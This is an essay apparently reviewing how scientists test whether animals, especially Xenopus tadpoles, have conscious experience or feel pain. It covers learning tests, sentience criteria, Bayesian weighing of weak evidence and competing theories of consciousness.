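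Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, object to treating it as a single test. It is a theory that one mechanism makes all of these forms of learning possible and is sufficient for a minimal kind of consciousness. The theory could therefore be wrong in two ways. Different mechanisms might produce the different abilities, in which case many animals should have some of them but not others. Or one mechanism might produce them all without producing any experience.

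Experiments can test the first possibility, but the second is much harder to exclude. The human evidence covers the ingredients of the package only one at a time, and it is mixed. Inferring experience from the package therefore depends mostly on the list of features. Someone who thinks a system could have every listed feature without having experience will not accept the package as a sign of experience. For everyone else, the package is a better sign than simple learning, because nobody has shown that an isolated spinal cord can do all of these things.

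### Does experience make learning easier?

Birch's weaker claim, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis, is that perceiving a stimulus consciously makes a cluster of tasks involving it easier than perceiving it unconsciously does. His main candidates for the cluster are trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and learning across the senses. He leaves open which theory of consciousness is true and why experience should have this effect.

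One person who learns, while asleep, to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time refutes the claim that trace conditioning requires awareness, but not the claim that awareness makes it easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* makes a similar argument that if consciousness facilitates a behaviour in people, seeing that behaviour in an animal can raise the probability that the animal is conscious. How much it should raise that probability depends on how much awareness helps in people and on whether the animal's brain works similarly enough.

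The hypothesis is also why Crump and Birch propose looking for one threshold shared by many tasks. Applied to learning, it predicts that if a mask stops an animal from learning across a gap, it should also stop the animal from quickly reversing what it has learned and from using the stimulus across senses. Finding only one of these abilities in an animal is weak evidence.

Fruit flies are a useful test of how much trace conditioning can show. In *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, Grover and colleagues (2022) trained flies in a virtual-reality arena, where a visual pattern predicted heat. The flies learned this even in trace conditioning, when a gap separated the pattern from the heat. Certain neurons in a ring-shaped part of the brain stayed active through the gap, and their activity faded more slowly with repeated training. Distracting the fly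 disrupted this activity. One type of dopamine receptor played a part in learning both with and without the gap, but another was needed only to sustain the activity across the gap.

Flies show trace conditioning and appear to meet the stricter test that Droege and colleagues proposed. Grover and colleagues point out the similarity to arousal and demanding learning in mammals. This could mean that flies have experience, or that a few neurons can hold a signal for several seconds without it. The experiment explains the learning well in terms of those neurons but does not show whether experience accompanies their activity. James's remark about headless frogs applies here too.

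The facilitation hypothesis is still viable, because it doesn't depend on trace conditioning alone being decisive. It would gain support if flies also had the other abilities in the cluster and lost them all at once. Flies can learn reversals, and Guo and Guo (2005) found that a memory could transfer between vision and smell. But these separate experiments, which used different stimuli, show only that flies have several of the abilities, not that the abilities depend on whether a fly consciously perceives a particular pattern. A masking experiment on flies, with the same pattern in all three tasks, would be much more informative than another demonstration of trace conditioning.

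### Which of these can tadpoles do?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evidence on amphibians "surprisingly thin" either way. It reports that the physiologist Michel Cabanac excluded them from the conscious animals partly because experiments had failed to make them avoid a taste that preceded illness, which also requires an animal to link events separated in time. But it notes that poison dart frogs in water mazes use something like a mental map.

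Tadpoles of other species can learn from smell. Mathis and colleagues (2008) exposed wood frog eggs to the smell of a newt together with chemicals from crushed tadpoles, and after hatching, the young treated the newt's smell as a danger. Hayes and colleagues report that conditioning *Xenopus* tadpoles was difficult before the automated colour test, and they mention no experiment on trace conditioning. In mammals, trace conditioning usually depends on the hippocampus. The tadpole's counterpart, the medial pallium, starts to develop around stage 42 and is still growing when the animals are given the colour test. Its function at that age is largely unexplored.

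The Tufts equipment could probably run a trace experiment. The whole dish would turn red for a few seconds, then blue. After a short gap, a shock would come everywhere except at the edge. A tadpole that learned would move to the edge during the gap. A second group would get the shock while the light was still red, and a third would get lights and shocks at unrelated times. If only the third group failed, tadpoles could learn across a gap. If the second group learned and the first did not, the gap would be the likely problem. The experimenters would also have to check that the tadpole's eye doesn't keep responding after the red light ends, since then there would be no real gap between the signal and the shock.

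The table covers *Xenopus* tadpoles only. "No test" means that Hayes and colleagues' review describes none.

| Kind of learning | Result in tadpoles | Value as evidence of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Responding less to a repeated stimulus | Shown: they stop reacting to switching bars if the trials are too close together | Very little |
| Lasting improvement after seeing moving stripes | Shown: half an hour of stripes improves dodging for at least a day | Very little |
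| Avoiding a colour that came with a shock | Shown for red, not for blue | Little, if a spinal cord can learn without experience |
| Losing the avoidance when shocks stop | Shown | Little |
| Learning for a reward | No established method | Little by itself |
| Rapid reversal | No test: the failed colour swap was not clearly a reversal in animals that had already learned | Some, particularly if they improve with each swap |
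| Trace conditioning | No test | Some, particularly if distraction prevents it |
| Using in one sense what they learned in another | No test: they combine faint stripes and clicks, but this need not involve learning | Some |
| Learning about combinations, or second-order conditioning | No test | Some, as part of the package |
| The whole cluster appearing and disappearing with a mask | No test | The most of any item here, though signal strength could still explain it |

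## Do tests for pain tell us more than tests for vision?

Whether the shock in the colour test feels bad may matter more morally than whether the tadpole has a visual experience of the light. Suffering does not require vision, and an animal that had visual experiences could not suffer if nothing ever felt good or bad to it. Tests for pain therefore address a more important question, but they are not yet any better than tests for vision at distinguishing a felt state from an unfelt one.

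Nociception is the detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, give the example of touching a hot stove. Nociception makes the hand pull back, and the pain comes after the hand has started to move. A similar withdrawal in an animal is therefore not evidence that it feels pain.

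The tadpoles' shock may not be a nociceptive stimulus, since an electric current can excite nerve fibres that detect touch as well as those that detect damage. Li, Wagner and Porter (2014) note in *Behavioral Observation of Xenopus Tadpole Swimming for Neuroscience Labs* that activating the touch receptors in a tadpole's skin can start it swimming. The tadpoles might feel the shock as pain, as touch, or not at all.

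Evidence about one kind of experience may also reveal little about another. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, point out that people who are blind from damage to the visual cortex still feel pain, and people who cannot feel pain still see. They conclude that evidence of visual awareness has no bearing on the capacity for pain. That seems too strong, since many people who doubt that tadpoles feel pain doubt that tadpoles experience anything, and good evidence of visual experience would remove that more general doubt.

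### What each test excludes

Mason and Lavery collected reports of what four kinds of subject can do: plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are unaware of a stimulus. They assume that none of these subjects consciously feels the stimulus. If this assumption is right, any sign of pain these subjects show can occur without pain.

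Tending a wound is more informative than flinching, because an animal that licks or guards an injury is responding to its location. This rules out general agitation and simple withdrawal, but the response could still be a reflex aimed at a particular place. Headless frogs wipe acid off the right spot, and rats without a cerebrum turn towards an injury and lick or bite it. But these rats go back to grooming as if nothing had happened once the harmful stimulus stops, while intact rats keep licking the wound and avoid the experimenter. Tending that outlasts the stimulus is therefore better evidence than an immediate response, although inflammation might keep a reflex going.

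In a trade-off test, an animal must accept something harmful to get a reward. If it crosses a weakly electrified area for food but not a strongly electrified one, and accepts more shock when hungrier, its response to shock is not a fixed reflex. But hunger might suppress the reflex without the animal weighing anything. Even in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, the presence of another anemone can inhibit some reflexes. Crump and colleagues therefore look for evidence that the animal compares harm and reward on a common scale. An experimenter could measure how much food offsets each strength of shock and each dose of a bitter chemical, then use those results to predict the animal's choices when it faces both harms at once. Accurate predictions would rule out simple suppression, but an unconscious process could still make the comparison.

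An animal that avoids a place where it was injured is not reacting directly to the harmful stimulus, which is no longer there, but it may have learned to avoid the place unconsciously. Cats without a cerebrum have learned that one tone predicts a shock and another does not, and learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. Learning a new action without a cerebrum may be harder. Rats without one did not learn to climb onto a platform to escape water, while rats that had lost only the cortex did.

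Researchers can also test whether a painkiller changes an animal's response. In *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, all 13 Norway lobsters that received a shock without a painkiller flipped their tails. Seven of 13 did so after lidocaine and three of 13 after aspirin. The drugs probably affected the response, but a drug can do that by numbing the nerves that detect the shock or by weakening the animal's movements.

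Sedation or paralysis is a less plausible explanation for a painkiller's effect when the drug makes an animal more active. Zebrafish larvae swim less in 0.1% acetic acid, and aspirin, lidocaine and morphine each prevent this. A drug that only sedated or paralysed the larvae would not make them swim more. The drugs could still have blocked nociception before any pain arose, so the result doesn't show that the larvae felt the acid.

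No simple reflex would make an injured animal seek out a painkiller. The experimenter needs uninjured animals for comparison, because some painkillers are rewarding in themselves. Even then, a drug might reinforce behaviour without a conscious feeling of relief. Mason and Lavery describe an experiment in which people formerly addicted to opioids pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported not feeling them. However, the experimenters had told these people what to do, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can learn a new action for a reward they do not feel.

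### Frogs, acid and morphine

Most research on painkillers in amphibians uses the acetic acid test. *Testing and comparison of non opioid analgesics in amphibians* (Stevens, MacIver and Newman, 2001) describes the procedure. The experimenter puts drops of acetic acid on a frog's thigh, starting with a weak solution and moving to stronger ones until the frog wipes its leg. If the frog wipes only at a higher concentration after being given a drug, the experimenter counts the drug as a painkiller.

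The wipe is almost the same behaviour that Pflüger saw in frogs without heads. Since the spinal cord can produce it alone, the test measures nociception and does not show whether the frog is in pain. Opioids injected around the spinal cord raise the threshold for wiping, so their effect doesn't have to involve the brain either. Opioids also work when injected into the brain, which shows that a frog's brain can influence the response, but it can do that without the frog feeling anything.

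Sedation is another complication, since a drowsy frog may be slow to wipe. Stevens and colleagues tested barbiturates and antipsychotics, which can cause drowsiness, as well as anti-inflammatory drugs. An experimenter can check for sedation by testing whether the frog still turns over when placed on its back.

Frogs' responses to opioids also vary with the stimulus and the species. *Thermal, mechanical and chemical peripheral sensation in amphibians* introduced heat and pressure tests alongside the acid test, and reports that morphine raised the response thresholds of northern leopard frogs. In later experiments on the same species, high doses of morphine made the frogs less likely to withdraw a foot from a stiff filament but had no clear effect on their response to heat. White's tree frogs showed no benefit in either test. A painkiller's failure in one test is therefore weak evidence that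 a species lacks pain, because the dose or the stimulus may have been wrong.

*Quantitative and Qualitative Behavioral Measurements to Assess Pain in Axolotls* found no significant difference in behavioural tests over two days between axolotls given one of two opioids and untreated axolotls. The same caution applies here, because the tests included taps on the tank and jets of water, which may not hurt, and each group had only six animals.

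Stress can also hide a response. Zebrafish normally behave differently after losing a piece of tail fin, but *Acute and chronic stress prevents responses to pain in zebrafish* reports that stressed fish may not. The stress may activate the fish's own opioids and reduce the pain, or suppress the behaviour while the pain continues. Handling stresses frogs and tadpoles too, so an amphibian that does not react to an injury may still be in pain.

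*Frog in the well* (Lambert, Elwin and D'Cruze, 2022) reviewed research from 1990 to 2020 to find out which aspects of sentience scientists accept in amphibians and which they are still exploring. The review is a useful guide to scientific practice, but it assumes that amphibians are sentient because they are vertebrates. If many of the studies it covers make the same assumption, their number is not independent evidence that amphibians are sentient.

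### What is missing for tadpoles

Far less is known about tadpoles than about adult frogs. *Efficacy of Tricaine Methanesulfonate (MS-222) as an Anesthetic Agent for Blocking Sensory-Motor Responses* reports that in partly dissected *Xenopus* tadpoles, two anaesthetics, MS-222 and benzocaine, blocked activity in both the sensory nerves and the nerve cells that drive the muscles. This makes the drugs useful for surgery but unsuitable for a test of pain, because a tadpole that stops reacting in MS-222 may have stopped feeling or may be unable to move.

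Biologists often remove a piece of a tadpole's tail fin to mark the animal. Cane toad tadpoles that had a small piece removed under anaesthetic grew, survived and swam almost as well as others. That suggests the injury does little lasting harm, but an animal can grow normally after a painful injury.

No published experiment seems to have compared how *Xenopus* tadpoles behave after a tail injury with and without a painkiller. Such an experiment would need four groups of tadpoles, injured and uninjured, with and without the painkiller. If injured tadpoles swam less, and the painkiller restored their activity without changing how much uninjured tadpoles swam, the drug would probably be acting on the effects of the injury. Sedation would be an unlikely explanation, as with the zebrafish larvae.

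### Eight criteria for crabs, applied to tadpoles

Crump and colleagues set out eight criteria for judging the evidence that an animal is sentient, concentrating on pain. They applied the criteria to decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, and rated their confidence that the animals met each one, from "no confidence" (no evidence) to "very high" (no room for reasonable doubt).

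Only ratings of "high" and "very high" count towards the overall grade. Seven or eight criteria make the evidence of sentience "very strong", five or six "strong", three or four "substantial", and two "some evidence". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely", depending on whether researchers have tested the animals properly. True crabs met five criteria, so the evidence for them is "strong".

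The table applies the same scale to *Xenopus* tadpoles. The grades are rough and are not Crump and colleagues' own.

| Criterion | Evidence in tadpoles | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It has nociceptors | Adult frogs have them, and they are widespread in animals | High |
| 2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses | The tectum combines sight with touch and water movement | Very high |
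| 3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those parts | Touch signals reach the tectum, but signals of damage may not | Medium |
| 4. Painkillers or the animal's own chemicals alter its response to harm | Opioids work in some adult frogs, but the anaesthetics tested in tadpoles also stop movement | Low |
| 5. It trades harm against reward | Hungry tadpoles keep circling despite shocks, which might be a trade-off | Low |
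| 6. It protects an injury flexibly | No test found | None |
| 7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm | It avoids red after shocks, but not blue | Medium |
| 8. It values painkillers when injured | No test found | None |

The high grade for nociceptors is based on indirect evidence. Crump and colleagues were equally confident that decapods have nociceptors, for similar reasons. Related animals have them, and decapods have genes for some of the proteins involved.

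For the third criterion, *An early midbrain sensorimotor pathway is involved in the timely initiation* describes a midbrain pathway that helps newly hatched tadpoles start swimming promptly and in a suitable direction. This shows that the midbrain helps control swimming, but not that it receives signals from nociceptors.

Hungry tadpoles might keep circling because they judge that food is worth a shock. It is equally possible that hunger makes them circle regardless of what else is happening. Varying both the shock and the time since the last meal would help distinguish these explanations.

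The sixth criterion is hard to apply to a tadpole because, at the stage when it takes the colour test, it has no legs to wipe or rub itself with. An experimenter would have to look for another response, such as keeping an injured side away from approaching objects. If the tadpole doesn't do this, the reason may be its anatomy.

By this count, tadpoles meet two criteria, so there is "some evidence" of sentience. If the colour test worked with a yoked control, in which a second tadpole gets the same shocks as the first regardless of colour, confidence in the seventh criterion could rise to "high" and the overall grade to "substantial". The grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the animal is sentient, so one control group in a learning experiment could change it. Crump and colleagues say low confidence in a criterion often means that researchers have done little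 work on it.

They also warn against grading every species separately. Biologists have never studied sentience in most mammals, but they reasonably generalise from rats. Evidence from adult frogs might support a higher grade for tadpoles in the same way. Generalising from adults to tadpoles is risky, though, because a tadpole's brain is still developing and an ability may appear only later.

Counting criteria also hides differences in how informative they are. Crump and colleagues regard the eighth criterion as compelling on its own, while nociceptors could only be a small part of the case. Irvine wrote a commentary on which criteria matter most. Elwood (2022), in *Pros and cons of a framework for evaluating potential pain in decapods*, credits the framework with helping British legislators but doubts its usefulness for research, because nobody has investigated some of the criteria and others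 provide little evidence of pain. In their reply, *Animal sentience research* (2022), Crump and colleagues write that most commentators broadly support their approach.

### Does an unconscious version cancel the evidence?

Mason and Lavery would discount most of what tadpoles have been shown to do. They argue that if a spinal cord or an unaware person can show a response, the same response in a fish doesn't prove that the fish feels anything. They therefore reject wound-tending, simple avoidance learning and the effects of painkillers as evidence of pain in fish.

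We have good reason to distrust several popular tests for pain. Morphine weakens the tail reflex of a rat even when its spinal cord has been cut off from its brain, so showing that a painkiller weakens a reflex is not enough by itself to distinguish pain from nociception. Spraying lidocaine on the leaves of a plant, *Mimosa*, even makes them close less in response to a lit match.

A response can occur without pain and still be evidence of pain, if it is more common in animals that feel pain than in animals that don't. Suppose 90% of species that feel pain tend their wounds, and so do 60% of species that don't feel pain. If we thought a species had a 50% chance of feeling pain, learning that it tends its wounds should raise our estimate to 60%. If the two percentages were equal, the observation would be worthless, as Mason and Lavery say. Their examples show that these responses can occur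 without pain, but not how common that is.

Crump and colleagues take a similar view of their own criteria, calling none of them a "smoking gun" and accepting that an isolated spinal cord can learn and make simple trade-offs. They try to exclude the simplest responses by requiring more flexibility. This makes the criteria harder to meet, but it helps only if more flexible behaviour is more closely linked to feeling.

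Some of Mason and Lavery's assumptions are also less secure for a tadpole. They assume that a rat needs its cerebrum for experience because rats evolved to have one, but say that an animal without a cerebrum might not need one. A tadpole relies heavily on its midbrain, so something that a rat's midbrain does unconsciously might involve experience in a tadpole. The evidence from people shows only what conscious beings can do while unaware of a stimulus. Mason and Lavery acknowledge that an animal that had never had any experience might not be able to do the same things.

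Some researchers propose more demanding tests, including learning an arbitrary action to obtain a reward or avoid harm. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food. This would be evidence of feeling if people need to feel rewards to learn such actions, but nobody yet knows whether they do. The tadpole colour test is less demanding, because tadpoles already swim away from shocks.

Another proposal is to train animals to report their internal state. Researchers have taught rats to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety in people, and another lever when they have not received it. When these rats encountered a cat, they pressed the drug lever, as if to report that they felt the way they did on the drug. But an unconscious signal could also guide the choice. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest requiring more than 90% accuracy, because unaware people and pigeons without a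 cerebrum reach only about 60–70% in comparable tasks. They would also let the animal decline to answer. These refinements are sensible, but an unconscious signal could be reliable enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

Vision researchers have an advantage over pain researchers because they can mask a picture until people report seeing nothing, or compare the two halves of a monkey's visual field after damage to V1. It is harder to stop someone from feeling a burn without changing the burn itself. People with "numbsense" can point to where something touched them without feeling the touch, but their deficit is in touch rather than pain.

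### A painkiller test for tadpoles

The eighth criterion suggests a test that a tadpole might be able to take, because it relies on colours and needs no limbs:

1. The experimenter anaesthetises all the tadpoles, clips the tail fins of half of them, and lets them recover.
2. Over several sessions, each tadpole spends some time in red light with a painkiller in the water and some time in blue light without it. For half the animals, the colours are the other way round.
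3. When the drug has worn off, the tadpole swims in clean water in a dish that is half red and half blue.

If injured tadpoles spent more time in the colour paired with the painkiller, and uninjured ones did not, the drug would have been valuable to the injured tadpoles because of their injury. Sedation could not explain the choice, since the drug would have worn off by then. Apart from the drug's effects, the injured tadpoles would have to be in the same condition after sessions with the drug and sessions without it. Otherwise, a difference in handling could explain the preference.

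Crump and colleagues would regard this as strong evidence of pain. Mason and Lavery would not, because they think an animal can learn to approach a place where a drug reduces nociception without feeling any relief. The result would at least show that the injury has a lasting effect that a painkiller can reduce, and that the tadpole's brain uses this to guide a later choice. No experiment on an isolated spinal cord has shown as much. A failure would be hard to interpret, since the tadpoles might have healed before the test or been unable to learn about colours without shocks.

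## How should several inconclusive tests be combined?

Suppose a tadpole passed the colour test, a trace-conditioning test and the painkiller test. Each result would still have an explanation that doesn't involve experience. Together the results might make a better case than any one alone, but only if those explanations differ. If a single simple learning mechanism could produce all three results, the second and third would add very little to the first.

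### The marker method

Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025), in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, propose a way to gather evidence without first settling what consciousness is. They call it the marker method, and York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness* summarises how it works:

1. Choose a dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object.
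2. Find features of behaviour or anatomy that go with this kind of conscious processing in people.
3. Look for similar features in another species, and become more or less confident depending on whether they are there.

Researchers have to revise the list of markers as they learn more about people. Trace conditioning, for example, looked like a better marker before Arzi and colleagues found it in sleeping people.

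The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this approach to the early study of gold. People recognised gold by its shine and by how easily they could shape it, long before anyone knew about atoms. Some of their samples turned out not to be gold, but people eventually learned what gold is by studying the samples.

The problem is worse for markers of consciousness, because researchers don't agree on the first list. Supporters of global workspace theory, which links consciousness to information being shared widely across the brain, look for attention, working memory and the ability to combine different senses. Supporters of integrated information theory doubt that any such ability is relevant and look at how the brain is connected.

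A marker's value as evidence also depends on what else could produce it. Andrews and colleagues give the example of language, which is a marker of certain kinds of conscious thought in people. Large language models can imitate human conversation, so language alone is not strong evidence of consciousness in them.

### What makes a good test?

*Assessing tests of animal consciousness* (Dung, 2022) lists eight features that make a test more convincing. The table applies them to the tadpole colour test, but the verdicts are not Dung's.

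| Feature of a good test | Does the colour test have it? |
|---|---|
| People behave similarly, and the behaviour is not a simple reflex | Yes: trained tadpoles avoid red even when there are no shocks |
| Experiments suggest that people can do it only consciously | Doubtful: the human results are mixed, and a spinal cord can learn |
| Conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects | No |
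| It reveals selective attention | No |
| It requires the animal to integrate many kinds of information | A little: the tadpole must connect a light with earlier shocks |
| It reveals metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states | No |
| It uses masking or a similar method to change what the animal experiences while the stimulus stays nearly the same | No |
| Animals that pass it also tend to pass other tests | Unknown |

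The first three features strengthen an analogy with people. The analogy relies on a principle that the philosopher Michael Tye takes from Newton, that we may infer the same cause from the same effect unless we have evidence against it. Dung adds that the principle doesn't support inferring consciousness from a behaviour that people sometimes perform unconsciously. People can drive while sleepwalking, so even quite flexible behaviour may not need consciousness. Dung's restriction seems too strict, as it did when Mason and Lavery applied it to pain. But Dung is right that intuition is a poor guide to which human behaviours depend on consciousness.

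Attention, integration and metacognition are on the list because several theories connect them with consciousness. Archer fish, for example, show evidence of attention. They find a target that moves differently from its surroundings just as quickly when there are more distractors, and they show inhibition of return, a slowing of responses that can follow a cue in people.

To test for metacognition, experimenters let an animal decline trials. If it declines more hard trials than easy ones, and does better on those it accepts, it seems to register its own uncertainty. Researchers have reported this in rats and bees, though critics think simple learning about rewards could explain it.

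Dung also uses the list to find ways of improving tests. One example is the trade-off test. Even the nematode *C. elegans* may be able to pass a simple version of it. In 2022 Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a harder version, in which the bees weighed heat against sugar they could not smell. The bees had to remember which feeders had the better sugar, so they needed to integrate more information. Dung thinks most of the criteria Crump and colleagues applied to crabs are weak evidence by the list's standards, though good enough for deciding which animals the law should protect.

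### A worked example

Bayes' theorem specifies how much a test result should change a probability. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 kinds of animal have experience. Before any test, the probability that a kind picked at random has experience is 30%. If 80% of the kinds with experience pass a test, and so do 60% of the kinds without experience, then 240 of the first group pass and 420 of the second. Of the 660 that pass, 240 have experience, so a pass raises the probability from 30% to about 36%.

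A second test with the same success rates raises the probability of experience again if the two tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change an animal's chance of passing the other, either among animals with experience or among those without. In that case, of the animals that passed the first test, 192 of the 240 with experience and 252 of the 420 without it also pass the second. The probability is now 192 out of 444, or about 43%.

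But if the second test measures the same underlying ability as the first, so that every animal that passed the first also passes the second, the same 660 kinds of animal remain and the probability stays at 36%. Real tests will usually overlap only partly. The colour test and the painkiller test both require a tadpole to connect a colour with what happened there, so passing both would be weaker evidence than passing two unrelated tests.

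Evidence from weak tests accumulates slowly, even when the tests are independent. With these success rates, three passes would raise the probability of experience from 30% to 50%, and it would take 11 to raise it above 90%. Passing a single test that 80% of animals with experience pass, but only 10% of those without it, would raise the probability from 30% to 77%. Seven passes of the weak test would raise it slightly less.

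Weak tests also do little to resolve disagreements between people who started with different probabilities:

| Before the tests | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 30% | 36% | 43% |
| 90% | 92% | 94% |

Independence as defined above is compatible with the last feature on Dung's list, that good tests should agree with one another, because the agreement comes entirely from the difference between animals with experience and animals without it. If experience is what makes an animal pass, then animals with experience should tend to pass many tests and animals without it should tend to fail them.

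Weak tests would correlate very little with each other. For two independent tests with success rates of 80% and 60%, the correlation between passing each would be only about 0.04. With rates of 90% and 10%, it would be about 0.6. A strong correlation would therefore mean either that both tests are very good at detecting experience or that they share some other requirement, such as a good memory, but we couldn't tell which from the correlation alone.

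### Why failing can mean very little

With the made-up figures above, failing the test would change the probability of experience more than passing it would. Sixty of the 300 kinds with experience fail, along with 280 of the 700 without it, so a failure lowers the probability from 30% to 18%.

This assumes that every animal can take the test properly. Suppose instead that nine out of ten kinds of animal can't learn the task, for reasons that have nothing to do with experience. Of the 300 kinds with experience, 30 can learn it and 24 pass. Of the 700 without experience, 70 can learn it and 42 pass. The other 934 kinds fail, and 276 of them (29.6%) have experience, so a failure barely lowers the probability from its starting value of 30%. A pass still raises it to 36%, because 24 of the 66 kinds that pass have experience.

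Tadpoles may have failed to learn to avoid blue light because the training didn't suit them. Experimenters could make a failure more informative by pairing the test with an easier task that has most of the same demands, such as delay conditioning alongside trace conditioning. The calculation also assumes that experience doesn't help animals learn the task. If it does, being unable to learn is some evidence against experience.

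Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* describes a disagreement about whether missing markers can ever show that an animal is not conscious. The answer depends partly on how researchers choose their markers. Someone who thinks consciousness has a particular function can treat an animal's failure to perform that function as evidence that it is not conscious. Someone who chooses markers because humans have them has less reason to draw a negative conclusion, since an animal could be conscious in a way that doesn't resemble ours. Dung's criteria are of the second kind, and he says they are meant to identify consciousness, not to rule it out.

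### Which animals should researchers test first?

To know that 80% of animals with experience pass a test, we would have to know which animals have experience, and then we wouldn't need the test. Bayne, Seth and colleagues discuss three ways around this problem in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*.

One approach is to argue that a new test is a version of a test people already trust. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand when asked is conscious. Some patients can't move but produce the right brain activity when asked to imagine playing tennis, and it is reasonable to count that as following a command too. The argument doesn't extend to animals that can't understand commands.

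Another way to combine the tests is to rely on a theory of consciousness. But Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, and the number seems to be growing. The reasoning is also circular if researchers use a theory to justify a test and then use the test to justify the theory.

Bayne and colleagues prefer the "iterative natural kind strategy". It treats consciousness as a natural kind, a category like gold whose members share an underlying nature. Researchers begin with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and find out which tests agree. They then try those tests on neighbouring groups, such as infants, unresponsive patients and animals closely related to us. If two tests that agreed in adults disagree in infants, researchers lower their confidence in one or both, even when testing adults. They then start from the revised tests when studying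 groups less like us.

In their published reply, Brown and colleagues accept most of this strategy but object to the order. They want the first phase to include many kinds of animal, because researchers can give animals a wide range of tests and compare species and ages, which makes it easier to see which tests agree. They also complain that the original article left out almost all the tests that animal researchers use, and that its chart of tests suggested, for no reason they could see, that one measure of brain complexity might work on AI but not on birds.

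Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, answered that they had never meant to leave animals until last. They pointed out that researchers had first validated every test in the reply on people. For example, researchers linked rapid eye movements in sleep to dreaming because people described their dreams. Bayne and colleagues also asked which animals would qualify for the first phase, since few people would want to include placozoans, tiny animals with no nervous system.

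The disagreement is smaller than the exchange suggests. Researchers first need results from people to establish whether a test has anything to do with experience. But a study of human adults alone can't show whether two tests measure the same thing, because healthy adults pass nearly all of them. To find that out, researchers also need animals that pass some tests and fail others.

A tadpole's place in the order is unclear, because it is closer to us than an octopus is in ancestry and brain layout, but much further from us in what it can do. Bayne and colleagues raise the same problem about newborn babies and octopuses, and hope research will eventually show which kind of closeness matters.

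### How closely must an animal match a person?

Even if scientists agreed on how consciousness works in people, they would still have to decide how much of the human mechanism an animal needs to be conscious. Henry Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, calls this the specificity problem. A very detailed description of the human mechanism would exclude every other species, while a very loose one might count a thermostat as conscious.

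Branding uses bottle openers to explain the problem. Someone who had studied only corkscrews with two levers might conclude that a bottle opener needs a screw. Watching a device open a bottle by pumping air under the cork would show them their mistake, but there is no equivalent demonstration for a snail or a tadpole. To find out whether consciousness can work in several ways, we would need to know which unfamiliar animals are conscious, and to know that, we seem to need a theory that already covers them.

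Birch's approach leaves the choice of theory open. Shevlin starts from it, but would use theories and animal experiments to correct each other. If an animal had most of the abilities that go with consciousness in people but lacked one part of the human mechanism, that would be a reason to doubt that the part is essential. This is sensible, but it works best for animals with many of these abilities. Tadpoles have shown so few that they would give us little reason to doubt any theory.

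### What would the main theories imply about a tadpole?

| Theory | What experience requires | What it suggests about a tadpole | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Information is available to many parts of the brain at once | Unclear | How many parts must share the information, and which |
| Recurrent processing | Later stages of sensory processing send signals back to earlier ones | Possibly conscious | Whether feedback outside a cortex counts |
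| Higher-order | The brain represents its own mental states | Probably not conscious | How simple the representation can be |
| Merker's midbrain theory | The midbrain integrates information to guide flexible action | Possibly conscious, and more plausibly than on the other theories | How mature the midbrain has to be |
| Theories that require a cortex | Activity in a cortex like a mammal's | Not conscious | Why another structure could not do the same job |

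In people, the global workspace depends mainly on areas at the front and sides of the cortex. A tadpole has no such areas, but the theory may not require them. The tadpole's learning in the colour test may involve sharing information on a small scale. Bayne and colleagues note that the theory doesn't yet specify what would count as a workspace in other kinds of system. Nieder concludes that amphibians show no sign of working memory or voluntary attention, which counts against a tadpole having a workspace, though experimenters have hardly looked for either ability.

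Recurrent processing theory requires less, because the feedback can stay within the visual system. Feedback loops are common in nervous systems, so a tadpole could easily qualify. But Victor Lamme, who developed the theory, is unsure whether animals without a visual cortex see consciously or resemble people with blindsight. His difficulty in saying which loops count is an example of the specificity problem.

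Of the theories that don't require a cortex, higher-order theories are the least favourable to tadpole experience, because nothing in the tadpole experiments suggests that the animal represents its own mental states. LeDoux, who holds a higher-order theory, thinks the most advanced, self-knowing form of consciousness may be unique to humans. He allows simpler forms in some other animals, but these do not clearly extend to amphibians.

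Bjorn Merker's theory is the most favourable to tadpole experience because it locates consciousness in a part of the brain that tadpoles rely on. Blindsight is a difficulty for the theory, since the patient G.Y. denies seeing anything in his blind field even though his midbrain still receives signals from it. A defender could say that G.Y. does see there, as Phillips thinks, or that his midbrain's experience of the blind field doesn't reach the parts of the brain that control speech. If Merker is right, Mason and Lavery were wrong to assume that a rat without a cerebrum feels nothing, and some of the pain tests they rejected may be better than they thought.

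Brian Key argued in 2016 that fish do not feel pain because they lack the brain structures responsible for pain in people, and the same reasoning would apply to a tadpole. This argument is open to the corkscrew objection. Nieder's crows also had no layered cortex, so other structures can do at least some of what a cortex does. Humphrey, who studied Helen, excludes tadpoles on the speculation that consciousness is linked to warm blood and probably exists only in mammals and birds.

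Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt reach the opposite conclusion. They propose that an animal consciously experiences its surroundings if its brain contains point-by-point maps from several senses and the maps converge. They think vertebrates in general meet this condition, and the tadpole's tectum seems to fit it.

None of these theories identifies the stage of development at which experience begins. Michael Trestman, for example, connects consciousness with controlling a complex body that has jointed limbs and true eyes. That description fits a frog better than a tadpole that hasn't grown legs yet.

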